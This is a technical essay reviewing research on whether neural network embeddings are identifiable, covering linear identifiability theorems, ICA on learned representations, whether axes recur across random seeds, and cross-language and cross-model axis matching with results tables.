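Many classifiers and language models give output y a probability proportional to exp(xᵀg_y), where x is the input's embedding and g_y is a learned vector for that class or token. Multiplying the embeddings by an invertible matrix leaves the probabilities unchanged if the output vectors change to compensate. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves a converse, called linear identifiability. If two such models give the same probabilities for every input, and their outputs are diverse enough, then an invertible matrix relates their embeddings.

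The diversity condition is that the differences between output vectors span all d dimensions of the embedding space. A classifier therefore needs at least d + 1 classes. GPT-2 Small easily has enough outputs, with 768 dimensions and about 50,000 tokens. ResNet-18 has 512 dimensions in its second-to-last layer, so the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photo collection are enough, but the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 are not.

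The proof compares two outputs, y and a reference output 0. Dividing their probabilities cancels the normalizing constant, and taking logarithms gives

(g_y − g₀)ᵀx = (g′_y − g′₀)ᵀx′,

because both models have the same probabilities. Now choose d outputs for which the differences are linearly independent in each model, and make the differences the columns of the matrices L and L′. The d equations become Lᵀx = L′ᵀx′, so x′ = L′⁻ᵀLᵀx. The matrix M = L′⁻ᵀLᵀ contains only output vectors, so it is the same for every input. The differences between output vectors change by M⁻ᵀ, just as reading directions do, which makes sense because the model uses them to read its own embeddings.

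The same equations leave part of the embedding undetermined when the model has too few outputs. With 100 classes, the probabilities determine the embedding's inner products with at most 99 difference vectors. At least 413 of the 512 dimensions in ResNet-18's embedding have no effect on the output, so they could differ between copies in any way, including nonlinearly.

Roeder and colleagues' theorem assumes that two trainings produce equal outputs but does not explain why they would. Nelson and colleagues give a reason for the ideal case of unlimited data and perfect optimization. If exactly one of the output distributions the network can represent is closest to the true distribution of the data, every training reaches it, even if the network cannot represent the true distribution itself.

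### Nearly equal outputs are not enough

Two real trainings almost never give exactly the same probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of the gap between two distributions, and the standard training loss is equivalent to the KL divergence between the data and the model. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even when no matrix approximately maps one model's embeddings onto the other's.

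Nielsen and colleagues constructed two classifiers whose output distributions can be made almost identical while their embeddings stay almost uncorrelated. Each model has two-dimensional embeddings and output vectors that point outwards like the spokes of a wheel, with the embeddings of each class clustered around that class's spoke. The second model has the classes in a different order around the wheel. Both models give most of the probability to the correct class, and the other probabilities approach zero as the spokes get longer. When Nielsen and colleagues increased the length from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when an invertible matrix relates two sets of embeddings, never rose above 0.001.

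Roeder and colleagues' proof suggests why this is possible. It uses the logarithm of every output's probability, however small, whereas the KL divergence weights each difference in log probability by the output's probability. If a token has a probability of 10⁻⁶ in one model and 10⁻⁹ in the other, its log probabilities differ by 6.9, but the token adds less than 0.00001 to the KL divergence.

Nielsen and colleagues also found reordered clusters in real classifiers. They trained ResNet-18 with two-dimensional embeddings on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. In one copy, trucks lay between cars and ships, and in another, between cars and horses. The two copies had almost the same test loss, but their mean canonical correlation was 0.55. Their outputs also differed, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. The example therefore shows that equally good models can have different embeddings,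 but it does not test models with nearly equal outputs. Reordering is also more likely in two dimensions than in hundreds, because each class has few neighbours. In separate experiments with artificial data, wider networks learned more similar embeddings.

Comparing the models' logits, the inner products xᵀg_y before they are turned into probabilities, is a stricter measure of closeness and gives a better guarantee. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two models' logits are close enough on average, one model's embeddings are approximately an invertible linear transformation of the other's. A small KL divergence implies close logits only if no probability is too small. If every probability is at least τ in both models, the squared logit distance is at most 4(ln τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000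 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million and the bound is too loose to be useful in practice.

They tested the difference by training student models to imitate a teacher. On an artificial dataset, students that minimized the KL divergence and students that matched the logits were both 99.9% accurate, but their mean canonical correlations with the teacher were 0.58 and 0.999, respectively. On CIFAR-100, the correlations were 0.52 and about 0.77. However, on two of the three datasets, the students that matched the logits also had a smaller KL divergence from the teacher, so part of the gap may reflect how well each kind of student trained. Matching logits also doesn't help someone who trains two models independently, because neither model has a teacher.

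### Layers inside the network

Roeder and colleagues' theorem covers only the last embedding before the output. Analysts often apply ICA to earlier layers, as Liu and Han did with the residual stream. Nelson and colleagues prove a different result for these layers, and it depends on how much the rest of the network distorts distances.

Let h be the part of the network that turns an inner embedding into the output. Suppose that h changes the distance between nearby embeddings by a factor between 1/(1 + L) and 1 + L. If two trained copies of the model give the same outputs, their inner embeddings agree up to a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error of at most a constant times √(2L + L²).

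The proof starts from the equal outputs, h(x) = h′(x′), which imply x′ = h′⁻¹(h(x)). Neither h nor h′ distorts distances much, so the map from x to x′ doesn't either. A map that preserves all distances exactly must be a rotation, a reflection, a shift or a combination of these, and a map that nearly preserves them must be close to such a map. The error shrinks slowly as L decreases: √(2L + L²) is still 0.14 when L is 0.01, and making it ten times smaller requires an L about a hundred times smaller.

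This result is consistent with the earlier example, in which a stretch tripled one coordinate without changing the output. The next layer had to shrink that coordinate to a third to compensate. If that layer preserved distances before the change, L is now 2, and the theorem allows a large error.

Under the condition on h, two different embeddings can never give the same output, because h would then shrink the distance between them to zero. The toy model's next layer ignored royalty, so no value of L would work for it. Classifiers discard much of their input by design, so the theorem fits them less naturally than it fits autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct their input. Nelson and colleagues also apply the theorem to classifiers and language models, but they acknowledge that the condition is hard to check, so they test its consequences on trained models instead.

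Their second theorem covers ICA. If an invertible matrix relates the embeddings of two trainings up to an error ε, then the scores after whitening and ICA agree up to a signed permutation and an error of at most aε + bε². The constants a and b depend on the variances of the embedding and on ICA's measure of non-Gaussianity.

These constants can be large. Whitening divides each PCA coordinate by its standard deviation, so an error of 0.01 along an axis with a standard deviation of 0.01 becomes an error of 1. A small disturbance can also move a nearly Gaussian component a long way. The theorem therefore predicts that strong components will survive small differences between trainings, but it guarantees little about components that are nearly Gaussian or have low variance. It also assumes that ICA has converged well in both copies.

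### Recurring and being right

Both theorems concern statistical identifiability, which means agreement between trainings. Nelson and colleagues use the term "structural identifiability" for agreement with the true factors behind the data. Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability under mild conditions, but the reverse is false.

One of their examples is linear regression. If the true relationship between two quantities is a curve but everyone fits a straight line, they will all get the same line given enough data. The result is reproducible, but it is only the straight line that best approximates the curve.

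Nelson and colleagues need further assumptions to guarantee that ICA also finds the true factors behind the data, because agreement between trainings does not establish how the data were produced. The factors must be independent and non-Gaussian, and the process that turns them into data must not distort distances much. The model must be an autoencoder that reconstructs its input perfectly. They illustrate the condition on distances with a white square that moves across a black image. Each small step to the right turns the same number of pixels white on one side and black on the other, so equal steps change the image by equal amounts. If the square can also change size, a step changes more pixels when the square is large, but limiting the range of sizes limits the distortion.

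### Too few dimensions

In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) study what happens when an embedding is too small for its task. They assume that each input's correct label depends on hidden factors through a softmax, the same formula the classifier uses. The effective dimension n is the number of independent combinations of these factors that affect the label.

If the embedding has at least n dimensions, then in every optimal model the part that affects the predictions is a linear function of the factors. Any extra dimensions are unconstrained. If the embedding has fewer than n dimensions, no linear function can reproduce the correct probabilities, and the best embedding is generally a nonlinear function of the factors. ICA can't recover the factors in that case, because it only undoes linear mixing.

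Zhou and Klindt tested this with n = 8 and embeddings of 2 to 10 dimensions. With fewer than eight dimensions, a nonlinear network fitted the labels better than a linear one for all three distributions of factors they tried. With eight or more, both networks fitted the labels almost perfectly.

These results concern recovery of the true factors and don't show that two small models would disagree. If two small models have exactly the same outputs and satisfy the diversity condition, Roeder and colleagues' theorem still applies, so a matrix relates their embeddings even though both distort the factors. Two models can disagree when several output distributions are equally good. For example, if two properties matter equally and a model has room for only one, one training might keep the first and another the second.

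We don't know which case describes large language models. GPT-2 Small predicts about 50,000 possible tokens from 768 dimensions, so its effective dimension could easily exceed its width, but nobody can observe the true factors behind text to count them.

### Embeddings that agree but have no axes

Some training methods are designed to remove the non-Gaussianity that ICA needs. *LeJEPA* (2025), by Balestriero and LeCun, describes a way to train image models without labels. One term in the loss trains the model to give similar embeddings to two views of the same content, such as two crops of a photograph. A second term, called SIGReg, pushes the embeddings towards an isotropic Gaussian, which has the same variance in every direction. Without SIGReg, the model could satisfy the first term by giving every image the same embedding.

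Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) proved in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* that this method can recover hidden factors up to a rotation or reflection. They assume that the factors are independent and Gaussian, and that each has correlation ρ between the two views. Any coordinate of the embedding can be written as the sum of a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. These parts have correlations of ρ, ρ² and ρ³ between views. If ρ is 0.9, the correlations are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73, so any nonlinear part makes the two embeddings less similar. The best embedding is therefore linear, and requiring it to be an isotropic Gaussian leaves only a rotation or reflection.

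Unlike the guarantee based on KL divergence, this guarantee weakens gradually when training falls slightly short of the optimum. In simulations, the embeddings recovered up to 2,048 factors almost perfectly, but recovery was worse when the factors were not Gaussian. For images of a two-jointed robot arm, a linear function of the joint angles explained 95% of the variance in the embedding when the angles came from a Gaussian distribution, but at most 50% when they came from the movements of a trained controller.

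Within the class of processes Klindt and colleagues study, the linear guarantee holds only for Gaussian factors. They point out that this reverses the usual situation in ICA, where Gaussian sources are the ones that cannot be separated. Two ideal trainings would therefore agree perfectly after the right rotation, but ICA could not find that rotation, and their ICA axes would be unrelated.

Trained LeJEPA models don't fully reach this ideal. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) first tested whether SIGReg can detect embeddings that use too few dimensions. They minimized SIGReg over batches of 256 points in a 64-dimensional space, keeping each batch in a lower-dimensional subspace. A statistical test based on SIGReg accepted as Gaussian every batch that used only 48 dimensions and 90% of those that used only 32.

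Das and Chaudhari also found that the two terms of the loss conflict. Views of an ambiguous image tend to have embeddings that point in different directions, and the model can reduce the distance between them by shortening them. An embedding's length therefore depends on its direction, whereas the two are independent in an isotropic Gaussian.

These departures may not give ICA anything useful. If the lengths varied too much but did not depend on direction, every direction would have the same long tails, so there would still be no preferred axes. The lengths do depend on direction, so ICA might find some axes that recur, but those axes could reflect how ambiguous the images are instead of a nameable property.

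### Using the observations to choose the axes

If the distribution of the embeddings cannot determine the axes, other information is needed. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) uses how the observations depend on each factor. For images, this is the set of pixels that change when a factor changes, which the paper calls the factor's dependency footprint.

Suppose one factor affects pixels 1 and 2 and another affects pixels 2 and 3, giving four links between factors and pixels. If a rotation mixes the two factors, each new axis generally affects all three pixels, which makes six links. DSReg searches for the rotation with the fewest links. If both factors affected the same two pixels, there would be four links before and after the rotation, so DSReg could not separate the factors.

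Zheng and colleagues prove that this recovers the factors up to a signed permutation under three conditions. First, the embedding must already be a rotated or reflected version of the factors, as in the ideal LeJEPA case. Second, no two factors can have identical footprints, although one footprint may contain another. For example, the brightness of a whole scene affects every pixel, including those that depend on one object's position. Third, the effects of different factors on a pixel must not cancel out in a fixed proportion across all inputs.

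DSReg estimates the links from data. It picks many sample points in the whitened embedding space and, around each one, fits a linear regression that predicts the observations from the embeddings of nearby inputs. It then finds the rotation that minimizes the sum of the absolute regression coefficients, which approximates the number of links. The method requires no labels or retraining.

On image models trained from pixels, DSReg recovered the factors about as well as a rotation fitted with the true labels. PCA, varimax and FastICA left them nearly as mixed as before. At least in these models, any remaining non-Gaussianity was not enough for ICA to find the factors.

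The footprints are a property of the images, so two trainings that meet the conditions should get the same axes from DSReg, up to order and sign. Zheng and colleagues have so far tested DSReg only on simulated and rendered data. The footprints also depend on the format of the observations, since a factor that changes a few pixels may change every coefficient of a compressed image. Because tokens are discrete, applying the idea to a language model would require another way to measure which parts of a text depend on which factor.

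## What happens to the axes when a model is retrained from another random seed?

The theory predicts that strongly non-Gaussian components will return after retraining if an invertible matrix relates the original and retrained models' embeddings closely enough. Testing this requires copies of a model that differ only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights. There is little published evidence from such copies. One study applied ICA to them, and two others found differences between seeds without using ICA.

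### Aligning four pairs of models

Nelson and colleagues tested their theorems on four pairs of trained models. Two pairs come from true reruns of the same model, the language model Pythia-160M in one and the image classifier ResNet-18 in the other. The other two pairs are masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of an image. In one of these pairs, the models differ in size, so the comparison tests more than a change of seed. In the other, the models share an architecture and training data, but they are off-the-shelf models whose training may have differed in other details.

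For each pair, they compared four ways of aligning the two sets of embeddings. The simplest only reorders the raw coordinates and flips their signs. A rigid map rotates or reflects the embeddings and scales them all by one factor, and a linear map can be any matrix. For the fourth, they fitted ICA to each model separately and matched the components one to one. The table gives the average distance left between the two embeddings of the same input after alignment, as a share of the largest distance between any two embeddings.

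| Pair | Raw coordinates, matched | Best rigid map | Best linear map | ICA | ICA efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, two seeds | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 25% |
| ResNet-18, two seeds | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 | 40% |
| Masked autoencoders, same size | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.145 | 59% |
| Masked autoencoders, different sizes | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 0.175 | 38% |

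ICA efficiency is the improvement from ICA divided by the improvement from the rigid map. For Pythia, this is (0.219 − 0.202)/(0.219 − 0.150), or 25%.

ICA had a lower error than the matched raw coordinates in every pair, even though each fit used only one model's embeddings. This suggests that retraining preserves some of the axes. But Nelson and colleagues did not include a random rotation of the whitened embeddings in this comparison, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from ICA's choice of axes.

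The efficiency figures also depend on using the rigid map as the standard. ICA starts by whitening, so in theory it can undo any invertible matrix, which arguably makes the linear map a fairer standard. By that standard, ICA achieves 19% of the possible improvement for Pythia, 34% for ResNet-18, and 32% and 25% for the two pairs of masked autoencoders. The linear standard is slightly too strict, because all the errors are in-sample and a linear map has the most freedom to fit noise.

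In the table, the best linear map for the Pythia pair removes 40% of the error that remains after matching raw coordinates, compared with 82% for the masked autoencoders of the same size. This is weak support for Nelson and colleagues' description of the pair's linear alignment as excellent. Roeder and colleagues' theorem guarantees a perfect linear fit only when the models' outputs are equal, and two separately trained language models of this size probably differ in many of their predictions.

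Pythia's low ICA efficiency may also come from ICA's search for components. Nelson and colleagues kept every component and used a standard FastICA program, the kind that failed on most layers of GPT-2 Small. They report no repeated ICA fits to the same copy of Pythia, which would have shown how much of the disagreement came from the search and how much from retraining.

### Why an average distance says little about components

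An efficiency of 25% doesn't mean that a quarter of the components recurred. To see how distances relate to components, suppose that every component has variance 1 and that we have flipped signs so that all matched correlations are positive. If two matched components have correlation r, their mean squared difference is 2(1 − r). Adding this up over all d components gives

E‖s − s′‖² = 2d(1 − MCC),

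where s and s′ are the two lists of scores for the same input and MCC is the average matched correlation. The typical distance between the lists is therefore proportional to √(1 − MCC). With an MCC of 0.5, it is still 71% of the distance between unrelated scores.

A modest reduction in distance can therefore hide a substantial group of recurring components. The list of matched correlations would reveal such a group, but Nelson and colleagues report only the average distances.

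### Small autoencoders and cell images

In another experiment, Nelson and colleagues controlled how much the network distorts distances, the quantity that matters in their theorem about inner layers. They trained 60 pairs of autoencoders to compress each image of a handwritten digit to two numbers and then reconstruct the image. The activation function multiplied negative values by a factor α, and the other operations preserved distances as far as possible. Three such layers can distort distances by a factor of up to 1/α³, which is about 1.4 when α is 0.9 and 8 when α is 0.5.

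After excluding 11 pairs that had trained poorly, they found that the two copies agreed more closely, up to a rotation or reflection, when the distortion was smaller. Agreement at α = 1 is expected because the network is then linear, so its optimal solution is the plane of greatest variance, and only the orientation within that plane can vary. The intermediate values are better evidence for the theorem. Autoencoders trained on a single digit each showed the same pattern, so the result does not depend on how the network arranges the ten digits relative to each other. This matters because Nielsen and colleagues found that the arrangement of classes can change from one training run to the next.

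A second experiment, unlike that one, used ICA. Nelson and colleagues trained autoencoders on images with known factors, such as the shape and colour of an object, and applied ICA to the embeddings. They measured modularity, which is 1 if each component contains information about only one factor. On Shapes3D, a set of simple rendered scenes, ICA raised the average modularity over three training runs from 0.36 to 0.78, with a standard error of 0.02. On MPI3D, which has photographs of a real robot arm, ICA raised it from 0.42 to 0.44, with a standard error of 0.14 or less.

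These results are indirect evidence about retraining. If every copy has one component for each factor, the components should largely match across copies. The high and consistent modularity on Shapes3D therefore suggests that many components recurred, but the result on MPI3D does not. Both results are best cases because the researchers used the true factors to choose the training settings.

Nelson and colleagues also applied ICA to OpenPhenom, a large masked autoencoder for microscope images of cells. They trained classifiers to recognize cells with a particular gene disabled, and tested them on plates of cells not used in training. The score in the table is the chance that a classifier ranks an altered cell above an unaltered one, so guessing would give 0.5.

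| Gene | Raw embeddings | Whitened (PCA) | Whitened, random rotation | Whitened, ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIF3H | 0.682 | 0.724 | 0.725 | 0.749 |
| HCK | 0.670 | 0.693 | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| PLK1 | 0.803 | 0.811 | 0.792 | 0.815 |

ICA scored highest for all six genes in the study, although its advantage for PLK1 was very small. The choice of axes matters because the classifiers use decision trees, which split the data along one coordinate at a time. The random-rotation control shows that ICA's particular axes helped separate biological differences from differences between plates. But the experiment used only one trained copy of OpenPhenom, so it doesn't show whether another copy would have the same components.

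### Concept directions 90 degrees apart

Matching by raw direction gives a very different impression. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained nine language models with 125 million parameters on the same web text, changing only the seed, and five were usable. Oskin aligned two models by their read-outs, the matrices that turn a model's final embedding into a score for each possible next token. After alignment, one read-out explained 81% of the variation in the other (R² = 0.81).

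Yet the directions the two models used for the same concepts in their intermediate layers were 89.7 degrees apart on average, compared with 91.4 degrees for random orientations. When Oskin made the same measurement within a single model, the angle was about 20 degrees, so measurement noise can't explain the difference between the models.

Two random vectors in a space this large are usually close to 90 degrees apart. The squared coordinates of a random vector of length 1 in 768 dimensions add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each squared coordinate averages 1/768. We can choose the coordinate system so that a second vector lies along the first axis. The cosine of the angle between the two vectors is then the first coordinate of the random vector, which has an average of zero and a typical size of √(1/768), or 0.036. A cosine of that size corresponds to an angle about 2 degrees away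 from 90. Roughly 95% of random pairs are between 86 and 94 degrees apart. In two dimensions, by contrast, every angle from 0 to 180 degrees is equally likely.

Oskin did not use ICA, so the result does not show that components fail to recur. Perpendicular directions in two models can give every input the same score, as in the toy model, where a rotation moved royalty to the direction that gender had before. The paper also compares only one pair of models and doesn't explain how Oskin obtained the concept directions.

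The angle is hard to interpret. The residual stream can rotate freely only if every layer rotates with it. If the two models had differed only by such a rotation, aligning their read-outs would also have aligned their concept directions. The paper also finds that the layers in about the first two thirds of the network mostly write in directions that have little effect on the read-out, which may explain why the concept directions did not align. The read-outs contain little information about how to align the directions these layers write in, so a rotation fitted to the read-outs could be almost arbitrary in those directions.

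A better test would fit the rotation to the intermediate embeddings themselves, as Li and Ni did with the embeddings of ResNet-18. Oskin reports no such fit, so it is unclear whether the two language models had the same content in different orientations or whether their content also differed.

### Prescribing a basis before training

Oskin argues that if a model works equally well in any orientation, an engineer can choose one in advance. To test this, Oskin drew a random set of perpendicular axes for each training run and penalized the model if its embeddings were correlated along them. Let x be a normalized embedding and let the columns of the matrix B be the chosen axes. The coordinates along these axes are Bᵀx, and the average products of pairs of coordinates form the matrix M = E[(Bᵀx)(Bᵀx)ᵀ]. For each of the first six layers, the penalty is

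Σ M_ij²/(M_ii M_jj), summed over all i ≠ j.

The division matters because a model could otherwise lower the penalty by making one coordinate enormous. If the penalty were simply the share of M's total size that lies off the diagonal, this would bring it close to zero even if the model ignored the other 767 axes. Training also included a fixed rotation halfway through the network and a second penalty that kept the first six layers' embeddings perpendicular to the final prediction.

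Seven of eight runs produced usable models. In the first six layers, the remaining correlations, measured as the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries, were 3 to 28 times smaller along the prescribed axes than along comparison axes. They were still about four times smaller after Oskin removed the five directions of greatest variance, so the result did not depend on a few dominant directions. The models scored within the normal range on two language benchmarks, and their perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose only from 19.1 to 19.5.

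The experiment shows that an engineer can choose axes along which the embeddings are nearly uncorrelated, with little downside. Apart from centring, these are the axes PCA finds, so they don't necessarily correspond to concepts. Swapping the axes also leaves the penalty unchanged, so gender could lie along different axes in different models.

This weakens the paper's suggestion that models trained with a shared basis would be directly comparable without alignment. Oskin did not test the idea, since each run had its own random basis. The penalty also does not require a concept to fall on the same axis in two models. An analyst would probably still need ICA, or some other rule, to find the concepts and would have to match them across models by their scores.

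### When the content itself changes

A new seed sometimes changes the geometry of the embeddings as well as their orientation. In *Context Staircase*, Yao, Hang and Xu (2026) trained small networks on arithmetic problems in which each number has its own embedding. One task was modular addition, which here means finding the remainder when a + b + 1 is divided by a fixed number N. In one trained network, the embeddings formed a ring in which 1 was next to 20 and 20 was next to 39. The paper reports that changing only the seed could produce a substantially different geometry, because the embeddings settled on different Fourier frequencies.

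At frequency k, the number j sits on a circle at an angle of 360° × kj/N. If N is 40, each number at frequency 1 is 9 degrees further round than the one before, so consecutive numbers are neighbours. At frequency 19, each number is 171 degrees further round. Moving up by 19 numbers then gives 19 × 171 = 3,249 degrees, which is nine full turns plus 9 degrees, so the neighbours are numbers that differ by 19.

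Both circles turn addition of numbers into addition of angles and give every number its own position. Neither suits the task better, so the random starting weights can determine which one a model learns. Roeder and colleagues' theorem does not rule this out, because it applies to the last embedding before the output, and these embeddings are at the input.

No matrix can turn one circle into the other, because across the 40 numbers both coordinates of the first circle are uncorrelated with both coordinates of the second. The best linear map between them would send every number to the centre. An analyst comparing component scores would therefore find no linear relationship between a copy that used only frequency 1 and a copy that used only frequency 19, even though both could solve the task perfectly.

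Real embeddings can combine several frequencies, so two copies of a model may share some of them. Even if they do, ICA might not return the same axes, because kurtosis can't distinguish one pair of axes within a circle from another, as with the days of the week.

The seed affects the embeddings less in ordinary addition than in modular addition, at least early in training. Yao and colleagues started the networks with very small weights and found that the embeddings first arranged the numbers in order. This arrangement closely matched how often each number leads to each answer, which depends on the data and not on the seed. Odd and even numbers separated later. In modular addition, every number leads to every answer equally often, so these frequencies could not distinguish the numbers.

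Natural language is probably more like ordinary addition in this respect. Monday and Tuesday appear in similar contexts for reasons that don't depend on the training run, and swapping most words with each other would make the text less probable. Still, language may contain smaller groups of interchangeable properties, and the arithmetic experiments show that good performance alone would not reveal whether two copies of a model had learned them differently.

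### No one has matched the components across seeds

No published study seems to have matched individual ICA components across seeds of the same language model. The closest is Nelson and colleagues' comparison of two copies of Pythia-160M, which reports a single average distance. Suitable models for a direct test already exist. Oskin cites *PolyPythias*, a study of fifty training runs of Pythia-type language models, and the MultiBERTs are copies of BERT trained from different seeds.

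A direct test would first have to check whether ICA finds the same components each time it runs on the same copy of the model. If a component does not reappear, its absence from a retrained model is not evidence that retraining removed it. Researchers could fit ICA several times to each copy, keep the components that recur, and match these across copies by their scores on new text, with randomly rotated axes as the chance baseline. They could then report the share that recur across copies separately for strongly and weakly non-Gaussian components, which would test the theory's main prediction.

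They would also have to check that each copy had trained successfully. Four of Oskin's nine models had not, and one used fewer than about five effective dimensions in its early layers. Components from such a model could fail to match because most of the usual content was missing. Oskin notes that failures are less common with a carefully tuned training procedure, and that *PolyPythias* found outliers in roughly one run in 25.

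## Do models with different architectures, languages or training data share axes?

Researchers have compared ICA axes across very different models more often than across retrained copies of one model. These comparisons require matching inputs for each model. Two image classifiers can process the same photograph, but an English model and a Japanese model share few words, so researchers have to decide which words correspond.

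### Seven languages, analyzed separately

*Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, the best-known comparison, used 300-dimensional fastText word vectors for English, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese. An earlier project had trained these vectors separately on text in each language. The paper fitted ICA separately to 50,000 words from each language, so no language could influence another's axes.

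The researchers then used a bilingual dictionary to link the languages. For English and Spanish, it had 11,965 word pairs covering 4,991 English words. They chose the sign of each axis so that its longer tail was positive, and correlated each of the 300 English axes with each of the 300 Spanish axes across the word pairs. They matched the two axes with the highest correlation, then repeated this with the remaining axes until every axis had a partner. After doing this for all six languages, they sorted the English axes by their average correlation with their partners.

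The paper's heatmaps show the first 100 axes in this order, using the five English words that score highest on each axis and their translations. If the axes correspond, the translations should also score high on the matched axis and low on the others, producing a bright diagonal line. ICA gives a clear diagonal in all seven languages, and PCA does not. The first five ICA axes concern first names, ships and the sea, countries, plants, and meals.

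This is good evidence that some axes recur across unrelated languages. With about 5,000 words, the highest of 300 chance correlations would typically be only about 0.05, although long tails could raise this somewhat. But the heatmaps show only the 100 axes, out of 300, with the strongest matches, so the researchers' description of the axes as "nearly universal" goes beyond this evidence. The heatmaps also show only 500 of the 50,000 words, all chosen for their high scores in English. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and point to their correlation plots, which use far more of the vocabulary.

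Some axes may also be harder to find in some languages than in others. The median excess kurtosis of the axes was 30 in English but 12 in Chinese. The researchers could not tell whether the languages themselves or the training of the vectors caused the difference.

### From word vectors to BERT and photographs

The same paper compares fastText with BERT, which gives a word a different vector in each sentence. The researchers ran news sentences through BERT to collect 100,000 token vectors with 768 dimensions, and paired each token with the fastText vector for the same word. They gave less weight to each occurrence of a frequent word so that common words would not dominate the correlations. They matched all 300 fastText axes to BERT axes, and the heatmap of the 100 best matches again had a clear diagonal.

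Two models can share an axis even when their scores for a word differ. On the BERT axis for ships and the sea, two occurrences of "shore" had high scores, but a third had a score near zero because it came from the phrase "shore up", which has nothing to do with the sea. FastText can't make this distinction because it has only one vector for "shore".

In their later paper on cosine similarity, Yamagiwa and colleagues extended the comparison to GloVe, BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Pythia-160M. They report more than 100 axes with a common meaning in all five models, again based on matched correlations and heatmaps.

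For images, *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* compares five models on 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 100 from each of 1,000 classes. Their embeddings have 768 dimensions in ViT-Base and Swin-S, 512 in ResNet-18, 384 in ResMLP-12 and 368 in RegNetY-200MF. The researchers matched the other four models' axes to those of ViT-Base by comparing the axes' scores for the same photographs. They kept the 276 ViT-Base axes that had a match in all four.

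The plot of correlations between ViT-Base and ResMLP-12, which has a clear diagonal for ICA, is better evidence of shared axes than the count of 276. The procedure gives every axis of a narrower model a partner in ViT-Base, however weak the correlation, so 276 is not the number of shared concepts. If the partners were random, about 123 ViT-Base axes would still have one in all four models. PCA gave a higher count, 292, even though its matched axes corresponded less clearly.

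The researchers also linked the photographs to fastText through the names of the ImageNet classes. They split each name into words, so they paired photographs of the class "king snake" with both "king" and "snake". This method is crude, since the vector for "king" mostly reflects monarchs, but some axes still matched convincingly. One had high scores for photographs of bottles and beer in several image models and for "beer", "bottle" and "wine" in fastText.

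ViT-Base was trained to match images with captions, which could explain its agreement with fastText, but ResMLP-12 and Swin-S also agreed with fastText without such training. Models such as ResNet-18 and ResMLP-12 were trained to predict the same ImageNet classes that the comparison uses, so shared labels may account for part of the agreement between them. Photographs from outside ImageNet would make a stricter test.

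### Can matched axes translate words?

If the axes were universal across languages, matching them should be enough to translate words. The researchers tested this with 1,500 English words and five target languages (Spanish, French, German, Italian and Russian). They fitted ICA to each language's embeddings, matched the axes using one part of a bilingual dictionary, and tested translation on another part. For each English word, they found the word with the most similar scores among 50,000 in the target language, and counted it as correct only if the dictionary listed it as a translation.

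They compared ICA and PCA with two methods that use the dictionary to learn a map between the languages: least squares, which can fit any matrix, and orthogonal Procrustes, which allows only a rotation or reflection. The table gives the average accuracy for two collections of fastText vectors, one trained separately for each language and one already aligned across languages in earlier work. The researchers also repeated the test after distorting each language's vectors with its own random matrix.

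| Method | Separate vectors | Separate, distorted | Pre-aligned vectors | Pre-aligned, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 84.7% | 55.3% | 78.9% | 51.4% |
| Procrustes | 85.0% | 18.7% | 78.4% | 20.2% |
| ICA | 19.5% | 18.6% | 43.3% | 43.3% |
| PCA | 0.9% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.4% |

ICA's 19.5% accuracy is far above the 0.002% expected from guessing, so the axes share a lot of meaning. But least squares translated about 85% of the words using the same vectors, so matching ICA's axes one to one misses much of what the languages have in common. Distance between languages seems to matter too, since ICA translated 27% of the words into Spanish but only 11% into Russian.

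A rough calculation shows how a clear diagonal can occur with a low translation score. After whitening, the average cosine similarity between a word and its translation is roughly the average correlation over all 300 matched axes. If 100 axes have a correlation of 0.6 with their partners and the other 200 have none, the average is 0.2. Among 50,000 unrelated words with roughly Gaussian scores, the most similar one would reach about 0.25 by chance. The typical translation would rank below that word, even though a third of the axes matched well.

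The paper describes ICA as unsupervised but acknowledges that matching the axes requires a dictionary. But the dictionary has a much smaller role than in the other methods. The ICA method uses it only to match axes, while least squares uses it to fit a matrix of 90,000 numbers.

### Why distortion hurt Procrustes but not ICA

Suppose a rotation W maps an English vector x to its Spanish translation y, so y ≈ Wx. The distortion multiplies x by a random matrix Q and y by a different random matrix Q′. The map from English to Spanish becomes Q′WQ⁻¹, which is generally not a rotation. Procrustes fits only rotations and reflections, so its accuracy fell from 85.0% to 18.7%. ICA can still find the same axes because whitening undoes the distortion up to a rotation.

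Least squares could in principle learn the matrix Q′WQ⁻¹, but its accuracy also fell, to 55.3%, probably because the researchers looked for the nearest Spanish word in the distorted space. The distortion changes the angles between Spanish words, as the stretch did in the toy model, so a prediction that was closest to the right word may now be closest to another. ICA avoids this problem because it compares words by their whitened scores.

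After distortion, ICA did about as well as Procrustes, which the paper presents as an impressive result. The comparison favors ICA because the distortion was artificial. On the original vectors, a simple rotation was more than four times as accurate as ICA.

The researchers suggest that ICA did better on the pre-aligned vectors because of the alignment, but ICA's score stayed at 43.3% after random distortion destroyed the alignment. If the alignment was a linear map, it should not have helped ICA at all. The two collections probably differ in some other way, such as the text used to train them. Higher overall vector quality can't be the whole explanation, since least squares did worse on the pre-aligned collection.

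### Which matches are statistically significant?

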